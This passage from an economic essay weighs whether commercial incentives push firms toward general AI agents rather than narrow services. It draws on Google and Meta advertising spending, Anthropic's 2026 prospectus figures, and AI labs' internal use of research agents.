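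Stephen Salant (1982) described this possibility in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. Gilbert and Newbery had found that an established company might outspend a newcomer that was better at research. Salant objected that this result depends on the winner being unable to sell its patent. If patents can be sold, the better researcher wins the patent and the established company buys it.

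In the earlier example, the newcomer could earn $60 million by selling the general product to customers, while the established company would pay up to $70 million to own the product rather than compete against it. Both gain from a sale at any price in between. The prospect of that sale gives the newcomer more reason to build the product, even though the buyer has done none of the research.

The comparison is loose because Apple bought a non-exclusive licence and Google is not a newcomer. But Google now has another paying customer for Gemini. A company that decides not to build a general model can therefore still add to the commercial pressure by licensing another company's.

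### How general models improve advertising

When a website has space for an ad, a ranking model estimates how likely the visitor is to click on each candidate ad or buy something through it. Better estimates get advertisers more customers for their money, so they are willing to bid more. Recommendation models rank posts and videos in a similar way, and if people like what they see, they stay longer and see more ads.

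Small improvements are worth a lot to companies this large. Meta's advertising revenue was $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mint. At that rate, a better model that raised advertising revenue by 1% would bring in about $2.5 billion more a year.

Meta (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that it had shown 10% more ads than a year earlier, at an average price 14% higher. Together these increases account for nearly all of its 26% revenue growth. Meta said its AI investments were already bringing in "substantial incremental advertising revenue" through stronger engagement, better recommendations and more efficient monetisation. But it did not say how much, and higher prices may also reflect advertisers having more to spend.

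Alphabet has published more specific gains. According to MarketBeat, Schindler said in July that advertisers using its AI-powered campaigns got an average of 15% more conversions (purchases or other desired actions) or conversion value on search, at a similar return on their spending. Google also got 20% better at showing highly relevant shopping ads. These are the company's own figures, and neither measures extra revenue for Google. Advertisers who chose the AI tools may also have had more to gain from them than those who didn't.

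Some of the improvement comes from Gemini, a general-purpose model. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Schindler said Google had launched Gemini models in its advertising system almost every month for two years. The models help the system identify what a person is searching for, which improves how it matches and ranks ads. Google can now show ads on long, complicated searches that it previously struggled to make money from.

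In this case the general model adds to the profits of the narrow business, whereas Arrow's company lost sales of its old product when it launched the new one. The extra advertising revenue that Gemini earns for Google is a reason to have built it, and such an improvement is worth more to a bigger advertising business.

This probably doesn't pay for all of Google's AI research. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports a third-quarter loss of $7.66 billion in the part of the accounts that mostly covers AI research and development. To cover that loss through advertising alone, Gemini would have had to add about 9% to Google's $82 billion of advertising revenue, even if the additional ads cost nothing to serve. But Google also earns money from Gemini through subscriptions and its cloud business, so advertising doesn't have to cover the whole cost.

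An advertising system that interprets long queries doesn't need to be autonomous, so this is a reason to build general-purpose models but not necessarily general agents. But the two share much of their cost. On the same call, Pichai said that Google's latest Gemini model also ran Antigravity, a platform where agents plan and carry out complex software tasks.

### How much of the spending advertising pays for

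Meta's capital spending, most of which now goes to AI infrastructure, rose from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025. In October 2026, Meta narrowed its forecast for the year from $130–145 billion to $135–145 billion, which would nearly double its spending again. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in 2025. In February 2026, it expected to spend $175–185 billion that year. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that Alphabet had raised this forecast to $195–205 billion by July.

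Until recently, Alphabet could easily pay for this with the cash its businesses brought in. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars.

| | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Remaining cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, all of 2025 | 164.7 | 91.4 | 73.3 |
| Alphabet, second quarter of 2026 | 39.0 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

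In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent more than it brought in, the first such quarter in its 22 years as a public company. It did so again in the third quarter, and would have even without a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine. Cash from operations still covered 82% of Alphabet's capital spending that quarter and 94% of Meta's.

Nearly all of that cash comes from advertising at Meta, while Alphabet's sources are more varied. Advertising made up about 64% of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter, down from 72% a year earlier, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Its cloud business made $11.1 billion of the company's $40.6 billion operating profit. Some of the cloud profit comes from renting computing power to other leading AI developers, so Alphabet also earns money when its competitors build general models.

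Both companies have begun to seek outside capital. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026) reports that in the third quarter Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling bonds and $12.4 billion by selling shares. That was more than four times the quarter's shortfall, and Alphabet ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities. Meta is creating a new class of shares it can sell, and its directors cited the scale of investment AI requires.

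### What the spending can't tell us

Not all of this money is being spent on general agents. In February, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company was investing in computing for four purposes: developing frontier models, improving Google's consumer services and advertising, serving cloud customers, and newer businesses such as self-driving cars. She did not say how much went to each. Meta said its capacity could go to training models, to its core business or to new products.

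The division may not be fixed, since a company can use the same servers to rank ads one month and train a general model the next. The midpoints of the two companies' spending forecasts for 2026 add up to about $340 billion. Even a tenth of that would put about $34 billion into general models.

Google and Meta may also have been able to build general models without their advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable narrow business and paid for their models largely with outside capital. Investors would probably have funded general models at Google and Meta too, although steady advertising income makes both companies safer to lend to. The profits therefore seem to have helped them get money more quickly and cheaply, but it is much harder to show that their models would not exist without those profits.

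More advertising profit may add very little computing capacity when a company can't get enough chips or electricity. Pichai said in February that he expected supply shortages to last throughout 2026, and he named power, land and the supply chain as constraints.

Still, both companies behave as though their internal funds are limited. Ashkenazi said that the more capital Alphabet frees up internally, the more it can invest in growth. Meta plans to cut losses at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027, and to move investment to other priorities, mainly AI. If outside money were a perfect substitute for profit, neither company would need to free up funds internally.

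Profits also give managers more freedom than most outside money does. Meta said investments in its superintelligence lab would take longer to pay off than those in its core business. A start-up with the same plan would have to persuade investors to wait, but Mark Zuckerberg can spend Meta's advertising income on what he calls "personal superintelligence" as long as he controls the company. Meta's new shares will carry no votes, and the directors said they were creating them partly to keep him in charge.

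### Reluctance against money

On the evidence so far, profits from narrow AI have done more to fund general models than to discourage companies from building them. The clearest sign of reluctance is the delay in releasing LaMDA, which has another plausible explanation and ended quickly. In contrast, Alphabet and Meta's combined capital spending was $86 billion in a single quarter of 2026, mostly funded by their existing businesses. General models account for only part of that, but Google has kept increasing its spending as the damage to search became visible. On the same earnings call where Schindler blamed AI Mode for some of the slowdown, Ashkenazi said she expected capital spending to increase significantly in 2027.

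Some reluctance may remain. Chatbots threaten Google's search advertising more directly than Meta's advertising, because people ask chatbots questions they used to type into Google but still go to Instagram to see their friends' photographs. If the replacement effect were still important, Google should be more hesitant than Meta. Third-quarter capital spending was consistent with this, at 40% of revenue for Alphabet and 54% for Meta. But two companies are far too few to settle the matter, and these two differ in many other ways. For example, Meta's models had fallen further behind, which gave it another reason to spend more.

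The replacement effect would matter much more if the established companies had the market to themselves. In the example, the company with the narrow business builds the general product only if it thinks the chance of competition is above 40%. Google may have thought the chance was low when it held LaMDA back, but it could hardly have thought so after ChatGPT came out. As long as outside investors will fund companies with no narrow profits to protect, Google has little to gain by waiting.

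## What general agents have sold, and what investors are paying for

Companies without profits from narrow AI can build general agents only as long as investors expect those agents to earn a great deal. For years, most evidence about agents' earnings came from leaks and company announcements. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October 2026, provided much better evidence. An American company has to publish this kind of prospectus before it sells shares to the public.

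Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from access to its Claude models, so its accounts show fairly clearly what customers will pay for general-purpose models. It is harder to tell how much of that revenue comes from agents.

### Seventeen billion dollars in three months

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023. The table shows later figures, in billions of dollars. The figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and *Anthropic revised S-1*, the second of which covers an amended filing of 2 November. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

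| | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 0.97 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 |

A customer who pays $100 for Claude's work presumably expects it to leave them at least $100 better off, before subtracting its price, than the best alternative would. So the $16.96 billion is a rough minimum for how much more customers expected to gain from Claude's work than from their alternatives in those three months. Narrow models were among those alternatives, and they evidently did not meet all of these customers' needs. But customers can be wrong about what they are getting, especially while still experimenting.

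Anthropic's gain has been much smaller. It made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Its costs include developing models it has not sold yet, so it isn't necessarily losing money on each customer. According to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Anthropic earned 40 cents of revenue per dollar spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It returned to a loss in the third quarter because of $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

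Growth also slowed, with revenue rising by $6.8 billion in the second quarter but only $5.4 billion in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is close to saturation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a run of Claude models that users disliked and a strong competing model from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again. If thezvi is right, some customers preferred another general model, which would not support the case for narrow models. One slow quarter is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

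The revenue is also less secure than its size suggests. About 80% of it in the first half of 2026 was usage-based, meaning customers paid for the amount of text Claude processed, and many have made no commitment beyond the current year. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months. Another 5% to 7% came from customers who broke Anthropic's rules. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Customers who did this were paying for help building competing models, so their spending doesn't show demand for agents.

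OpenAI was still a private company in November 2026, and its figures are less certain. Its chief financial officer said that its run rate, a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, passed $20 billion in 2025. Reports in August 2026 put its recurring revenue at just over $40 billion a year. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. Such a large rise in seven weeks is hard to believe, so the reports may have counted different things. OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter, while Anthropic made its first operating profit, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

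### From chat windows to coworkers

In 2023, both companies mainly sold chatbots and access to the models behind them. That March, OpenAI introduced plugins, an early attempt to let ChatGPT act through other companies' services for jobs such as searching for flights. It closed them about a year later. In January 2025, it released Operator, an agent that used a web browser to order groceries or fill in forms. That July, OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into a broader product, ChatGPT agent, and it shut Operator down soon afterwards.

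OpenAI replaced both products with similar ones, so their withdrawal does not prove that nobody wanted them. But a general agent that could use any website did not quickly become a big business, even though it was closer than anything else on sale to the kind of agent Drexler and his critics debate.

Anthropic did much better with Claude Code, an agent for programmers that it released as a research preview in February 2025. Claude Code plans a change to software, writes it, tests it and fixes the mistakes. In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, which does office work by reading files and operating other programs. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". Anthropic did not give the number of users at either point.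 In September, it began merging Cowork with its chatbot so that a user can ask a question and then assign a long task in the same conversation.

The prospectus gives no daily or monthly user counts, but it includes some spending figures. Business users of Claude Enterprise who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5% of users, who did use Claude Code, spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. A coding agent can work through files and test results for hours, while a chatbot processes text only when someone asks it a question. Usage-based revenue therefore grows quickly when customers move from chatbots to agents, even if the number of customers stays the same.

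This probably partly explains Anthropic's net revenue retention, which was about 900% in September. As a group, business customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. The calculation leaves out individual subscribers, who pay a fixed price.

Anthropic divides AI products into three generations: chatbots, copilots that work inside one application, and "Virtual Collaborators" that take a goal and work towards it for a long time. It eventually wants to run millions of Claude instances at once on open-ended assignments lasting weeks, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). This is very close to the general agent that AI safety researchers worry about, so specialised products have not stopped Anthropic from wanting one. Customers may still not pay enough to make the plan worthwhile.

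Anthropic has warned investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the company using it, and that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous systems. A company could respond by removing the reviewers, as Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law predicts. It could also give the agent only jobs where a mistake would do little harm or where software can check the result. Until courts and insurers settle who pays for an agent's mistakes, many companies will probably choose the second, more cautious option for contracts and payments.

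### What customers have gained

Anthropic's prospectus includes several customer case studies, presumably among its best. Cabot Wealth's investment newsletter article *Anthropic's S-1* points out how uneven the results are. The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb cut the time needed to answer one type of research question from two months to five minutes. The software company Salesforce reported that output per developer rose by 151% in a year with Claude Code. But PayPal sales staff saved an average of 45 minutes a week, lawyers in a study of 31 firms recovered 4.3 unbillable hours a week, and staff in a pilot at the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, saved about an hour and a half.

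Cabot Wealth concluded that Claude is impressive in a few industries but gives most knowledge workers only limited gains. That seems fair of the case studies, but small gains can still be worth paying for. If an hour of a salesperson's time costs PayPal $50, saving 45 minutes a week is worth about $160 a month, more than twice the average bill for a business user who doesn't write code. But that saves far too little time to replace the salesperson, and Anthropic's largest ambitions depend on Claude doing much more of the job.

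Accenture, a consulting firm that sells services built on Claude, has limited its own spending on Claude to $29 per employee per month. Employees can exceed the limit if they charge the cost to a specific budget. Accenture seems to think that Claude is useful for some jobs but that most staff don't need much of it.

In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on their company's earnings stayed at 37%. If agents were very profitable for most buyers, that share should have started to rise.

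However, the earnings question shows only whether there was an effect, not how large it was. The 37% of companies that already reported an effect could have doubled it without changing the result. Companies also often pay for new software and training a year or more before they see the benefits. The survey is good evidence that agents have not quickly affected earnings at companies that had seen no effect before, but it provides little information about how much the most successful companies have gained.

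Many agent projects also fail. In 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of them by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. Even if that happens, the commercial pressure to build agents could still be strong. Suppose a company spends $1 million on each of ten agent projects and cancels six. If the other four earn $5 million each, the company has spent $10 million to earn $20 million, and it will probably fund more projects.

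A more serious problem for Anthropic is that customers may be paying for code that is of little use to them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Jones's account of weak links would predict something like this, because writing code faster does not help much if someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use the software.

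Releases and downloads leave out much of the software that companies write only for themselves. A bank that uses an agent to repair its old payment system may save millions without releasing anything. But if the pattern holds inside companies too, finance departments will eventually notice that their bills for agents have grown faster than their companies' output. Most companies pay by usage, so they can cut their spending quickly. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is therefore better evidence of what customers expected from coding agents than of what they received.

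Many customers' bills are still too small for them to mind. Fried reports that about half of the Fortune 500 each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. In the third quarter, this spending was less than 0.1% of those companies' total expenses. An optimistic investor can see room to grow. But measured by what they pay, even the companies most interested in Claude have so far handed over very little of their work to it.

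### Paying for work that nobody has automated

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had planned to sell them for $70 to $78 but charged $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most on record. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). The first trades, at $111.50, valued it at about $2 trillion.

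At $83 a share, investors paid about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue for a company with an operating loss. That price makes sense only if they expect much larger profits later. If they want a return of 12% a year, the company would have to be worth $2.6 trillion after five years. If investors then value it at 20 times its yearly profit, it would need a profit of about $132 billion. At a 30% profit margin, that would take revenue of about $440 billion a year, six and a half times its current rate.

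These assumptions are all debatable, and a more optimistic investor would expect growth to continue after the fifth year. But under almost any reasonable assumptions, most of the value comes from work that Anthropic's models don't do yet.

In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that that work could come from knowledge workers, such as lawyers, accountants and engineers, whose work it estimated was worth more than $40 trillion worldwide in 2025. Software companies traditionally estimate their market by multiplying the number of possible customers by what each might spend on software. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026) explains why AI developers prefer a different method. Software used to make workers more productive but seldom replaced them, whereas the developers argue that their models can do a growing number of jobs from start to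 finish. The venture investor Alex Brunicki told Fortune that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

An investor who starts from the $40 trillion figure has no reason to subtract the value captured by existing narrow models, because the figure covers only work that people do. A bank's fraud detector checks millions of payments that no person would otherwise look at, so most of its work was never part of the total. Where a narrow model has replaced people, the 2025 total already excludes the work it took over.

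Gartner expects companies to spend $26.4 billion in 2026 on the platforms behind narrow models. Even if the models were worth 50 times that, their value would be $1.3 trillion, or about 3% of $40 trillion.

Investors should care much more about narrow models that don't exist yet. In the example above, Anthropic needs revenue of $440 billion, which is 1.1% of $40 trillion. If future narrow models took half of all knowledge work first, Anthropic would need 2.2% of the rest, which is still a small share. Both figures assume that customers pay an agent as much as they pay people, which they won't. If competition holds the agent's price to a tenth of the value of the work, Anthropic's agents would have to do 11% of the world's knowledge work without the narrow models, or 22% of the remainder with them. Because the second target is much harder to reach, narrow models and low prices together could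 make a big difference to what investors will pay.

The $40 trillion is a very loose estimate. Fortune's headline figure in August was $30 trillion, and the value of knowledge work did not rise by a third between then and October. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* points out that such a figure is not a sales forecast and that no company expects to capture all of it. The share price is better evidence of what investors believe, because they paid it with their own or their clients' money. Even so, some of them may only have expected to resell the shares at a higher price.

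Investors applied the same reasoning to Safe Superintelligence, which had no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in June 2024 and announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The company raised $1 billion that September. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

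Safe Superintelligence had no customers to lose to narrow models. Its investors were buying a small chance of an extremely large profit. Ignoring the years they would have to wait, a one-in-fifty chance of owning a company worth $1.6 trillion is worth $32 billion. If they expected specialised services to halve the company's potential value, that chance would still be worth $16 billion, more than enough to fund a research laboratory. Narrow models would have to take nearly all of the potential value before investors lost interest in long shots like this.

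Some of Anthropic's investors have other reasons to invest. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of its shares alongside the public offering. All six make or sell chips or computing services, and a bigger Anthropic will buy more of both. Their investment could pay off through those sales even if agents are less profitable than Anthropic hopes, so it is weaker evidence about agents than a pension fund's investment would be.

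Raising money on expectations this large creates further pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* adds $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under less definite arrangements. Of the $895 billion, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than the company's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Cabot Wealth puts the amount due by the end of 2030 at nearly $450 billion. Anthropic can pay the first year's bills from its cash, which stood at $131.8 billion before the offering. After that, it needs a product that sells on a far larger scale than a coding assistant does today.

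Many of these contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the computers. Once it has signed, Anthropic can try to build a more general agent for less than a company that still has to rent computers. It could also use them to sell specialised services, but only if there is enough demand.

Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to build anything. Its seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make each system safe and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders' control and the company's large cash reserves make that promise easier to keep, but Anthropic must still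 pay what it owes its suppliers.

### Is a coding agent a general agent?

Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models for coding, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Ramp similarly found that engineering teams account for most of the AI spending it can assign to a department. Someone who agrees with Drexler could therefore argue that Anthropic's success supports the services view.

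An engineer uses Claude Code as a bounded service, in Shah's sense, when they ask it to fix an error, give it a spending limit and run the tests afterwards. The agent works unsupervised for a while, but its only goal is the repair. Coding is unusually well suited to services because a computer can check much of the work. On this view, Anthropic has built one extremely popular service and several smaller ones, and nobody has yet shown much demand for an agent that can act freely across a whole company.

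The case studies support this reading, since the largest gains came from software and drug research and the smallest from general office work. So does the spending gap between the best users of Claude Code and office workers who spend less than $75 a month. If companies badly wanted one agent for everything, more of the money should come from those office workers.

Two figures in the prospectus could instead mean that customers are giving Claude a wider range of work, but neither is very strong evidence. More than half of the customers who spend at least $100,000 a year used both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. But Claude Code is one of those applications, so a software company that uses it and also builds a programming tool on the platform would count, even if it used Claude only for code. Retention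 of 900% is also ambiguous, because customers could be spending nine times as much on the same task.

A better objection to the services reading is that "coding" covers many kinds of work. Rijo mentions that NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan a drive for the Perseverance Mars rover and write the commands for it. An accountant might use the same product to reconcile two sets of records, and a biologist might use it to analyse an experiment. All of them would appear in the accounts as users of a coding agent. Because so much office work happens on computers, an agent that can write and run programs can do many jobs that are not usually called programming.

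A coding agent can also build narrow models, which makes it similar to Drexler's service that develops other services. If coding agents did enough of the engineering to cut yearly set-up costs from $200,000 to $20,000 a model, the illustrative company with 10,000 tasks would build ten times as many narrow models, and a free general agent would add over a third less value. Strong sales of coding agents might then weaken later demand for broader agents, though an agent that can build a tool for any job is already fairly general. There seems to be no good data on how often companies use coding agents to build narrow models.

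Whichever reading is right, Anthropic can use its earnings from bounded coding tasks to train the next Claude, which will also run Cowork. So even if customers want only services, they still help pay for general agents.

The answer would matter for the future, though. If customers want only bounded services, the pressure to make agents more general should fade once those services work well. Better data could show whether this is happening:

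| What to measure | If customers want services | If customers want general agents |
|---|---|---|
| The range of jobs that one customer gives the same agent | A few kinds of job, much the same every month | Many kinds, with new ones appearing all the time |
| How often a person has to approve a step | Approval stays at fixed points in the work | Approval becomes rarer as assignments get longer |
| What happens when a good specialised tool comes out | Customers move that work to the tool | Customers keep most of the work with the agent |
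| The price of an agent that can do anything, compared with one limited to a single function | About the same | Much higher |

Anthropic could probably estimate the first two from its own records. Total revenue isn't enough to work out either, because $1 million from a customer counts the same whether the customer spent it on one repetitive job or a thousand different ones.

The last row is closest to the definition of commercial pressure as a difference between two profits. Suppose a developer charged $100 a month for a version of its agent that could only write software and $150 for an unrestricted version. If most customers bought the cheaper one, the extra generality would be worth less than $50 a month to them. If nearly all of them bought the unrestricted version, the developer could learn how much generality is worth by raising its price until they stopped. Anthropic has made this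 comparison harder by merging Cowork with its chatbot, because customers who want only one of them now get both.

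## Demand from the developers' own research

OpenAI and Anthropic use their agents to develop their next models, so they have a reason to improve those agents even when customers are satisfied with the current ones. A laboratory that does research faster can overtake its rivals, even if it never sells the agent it uses.

Suppose two laboratories each take 12 months to develop a new generation of models. One of them builds an agent that makes its research 1.5 times as fast, so each generation takes 8 months. It finishes its third generation after two years, a year before its rival. If each month of that lead brings in an extra $1 billion, the agent is worth $12 billion to the laboratory.

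The best alternative to the agent might be a set of specialised tools that together make research 1.4 times as fast. With these, the laboratory would finish its third generation after 25.7 months, only 1.7 months later than with the agent. The agent would then add $1.7 billion instead of $12 billion. So narrow models can greatly reduce this kind of pressure, but only if they are good at AI research.

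The value of a lead is unlikely to be this regular. If the rival buys the same tools, an agent that puts one laboratory 1.7 months ahead might win that laboratory most of the market. But the lead might be worth very little if the rival catches up before many customers switch.

### Drexler's argument that research needs no agent

Drexler expected AI to automate AI research, possibly at enormous speed, but did not think this required a general agent. He saw research as a collection of "loosely coupled" technical tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better model designs and designing chips, none of which needs a system that can do everything. A laboratory could therefore automate them one by one with specialised systems. AI would help develop better AI, a process now called recursive self-improvement, but no single system would have to improve itself.

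In Drexler's account, AI research might produce a general agent but does not need one. As with other work, he thought a single agent would be harder to build and no more useful. He also argued that an AI has to be good at developing AI before it can improve itself very much, so its owners could already use that skill for ordinary research tasks and would have little reason to confine it to an agent. He expected people to do less of the technical work over time and spend more of their effort describing tasks and judging results.

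If Drexler is right, the laboratories' own needs add nothing to the pressure to build general agents. In the example above, the specialised tools would speed up research by the same factor of 1.5 as the agent, so the $1.7 billion would disappear.

His argument depends on how loosely the tasks are coupled. When a training run goes wrong, the fault could be in the data, the code, the chips or the idea behind the experiment. A researcher may have to check all four, and what they find in one place affects where they look next. With a separate tool for each, the researcher would have to put the findings together.

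### What the laboratories use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, working on both deep learning and safety under human supervision.

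OpenAI's researchers mostly use coding agents, and for far more than writing code. Their use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs grew noticeably between January and August. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Narrow models are poorly suited to this kind of work because the problems are irregular and specific to one company's systems.

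Anthropic measures its own progress with an R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without humans. At the second-highest level, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

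Drexler was right about how people and AI would divide the work. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. But he expected many specialised systems, whereas both laboratories use a general-purpose agent for one bounded task after another. These are largely the same agents they sell. When OpenAI improves Codex, its coding agent, for its own researchers, it also improves a product, so it doesn't have to justify the whole cost by either use alone.

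### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report puts the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, up from just over $600 in August. At the 90th percentile, it was $23,000 a day. The median OpenAI researcher therefore used more in a day than Anthropic's heaviest business users spend in a month, which is $1,500 or less.

These are list prices, and running the agents costs OpenAI less. Researchers also don't pay for what they use, so some of the work may be worth less than its price. But when computing capacity is scarce, OpenAI can't sell the capacity that agents use for its own research, so heavy internal use is at least some evidence of value.

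OpenAI also surveyed its researchers about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff. These choices were hypothetical, so people may have exaggerated. Even so, these would be large sacrifices in a laboratory where computing power already limits progress. OpenAI asked about the value of having the agents at all. The answers would be better evidence about the commercial pressure to build general agents if it had asked how much researchers would give up to keep one when they already had good specialised tools.

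By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A workday here is eight hours, so this is roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Time an agent spends on an experiment counts the same whether or not the experiment succeeds.

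### What the agents still can't do

According to OpenAI's September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. In the later report, the share of such tasks that agents completed on their own rose from an estimated 13% to 35% between March and October, and the share for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. The "intern" therefore still can't reliably do a day's work without help, although OpenAI's definition never required it to.

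Results also vary by type of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

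Monitoring is probably the best opportunity for a narrow model, because laboratories do a great deal of it and know what a failing run looks like. Research judgement is a much worse one. Automating only the easy parts of research would leave the hard parts as bottlenecks, and Gans and Goldfarb found that this makes an agent that can do the hard parts more valuable. Something similar has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

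The same limit applies to the 26% figure. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of Anthropic's research time and now took none, Amdahl's law implies that research as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. Any larger gain has to come from work that people and Claude do together.

### How much faster the research has become

Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

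METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later tried to measure the effect from outside. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to unreleased results, computing data and staff. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report on the study in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, gives METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and very little to growth in computing power.

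On those figures, the use of AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, consistent with Anthropic's August statement. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous work, though it saw signs that this could soon change.

The estimate is very uncertain. METR measured progress with tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic, which could remove confidential information before publication, cut most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

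They have to trust the laboratories even more for most of the other figures. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that Claude also produced Anthropic's 26% figure. One agent searched internal messages and documents for about 15,000 research activities, another investigated how staff had carried them out, and a third rated AI's contribution. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. It also published the figure less than six weeks before its prospectus, when it had an obvious interest in showing that its agents were capable.

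A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be only a rating error, but it may overstate how sudden the change was. An activity counts only once AI does most of it, so a modest improvement in Claude could have pushed many activities past that threshold at about the same time.

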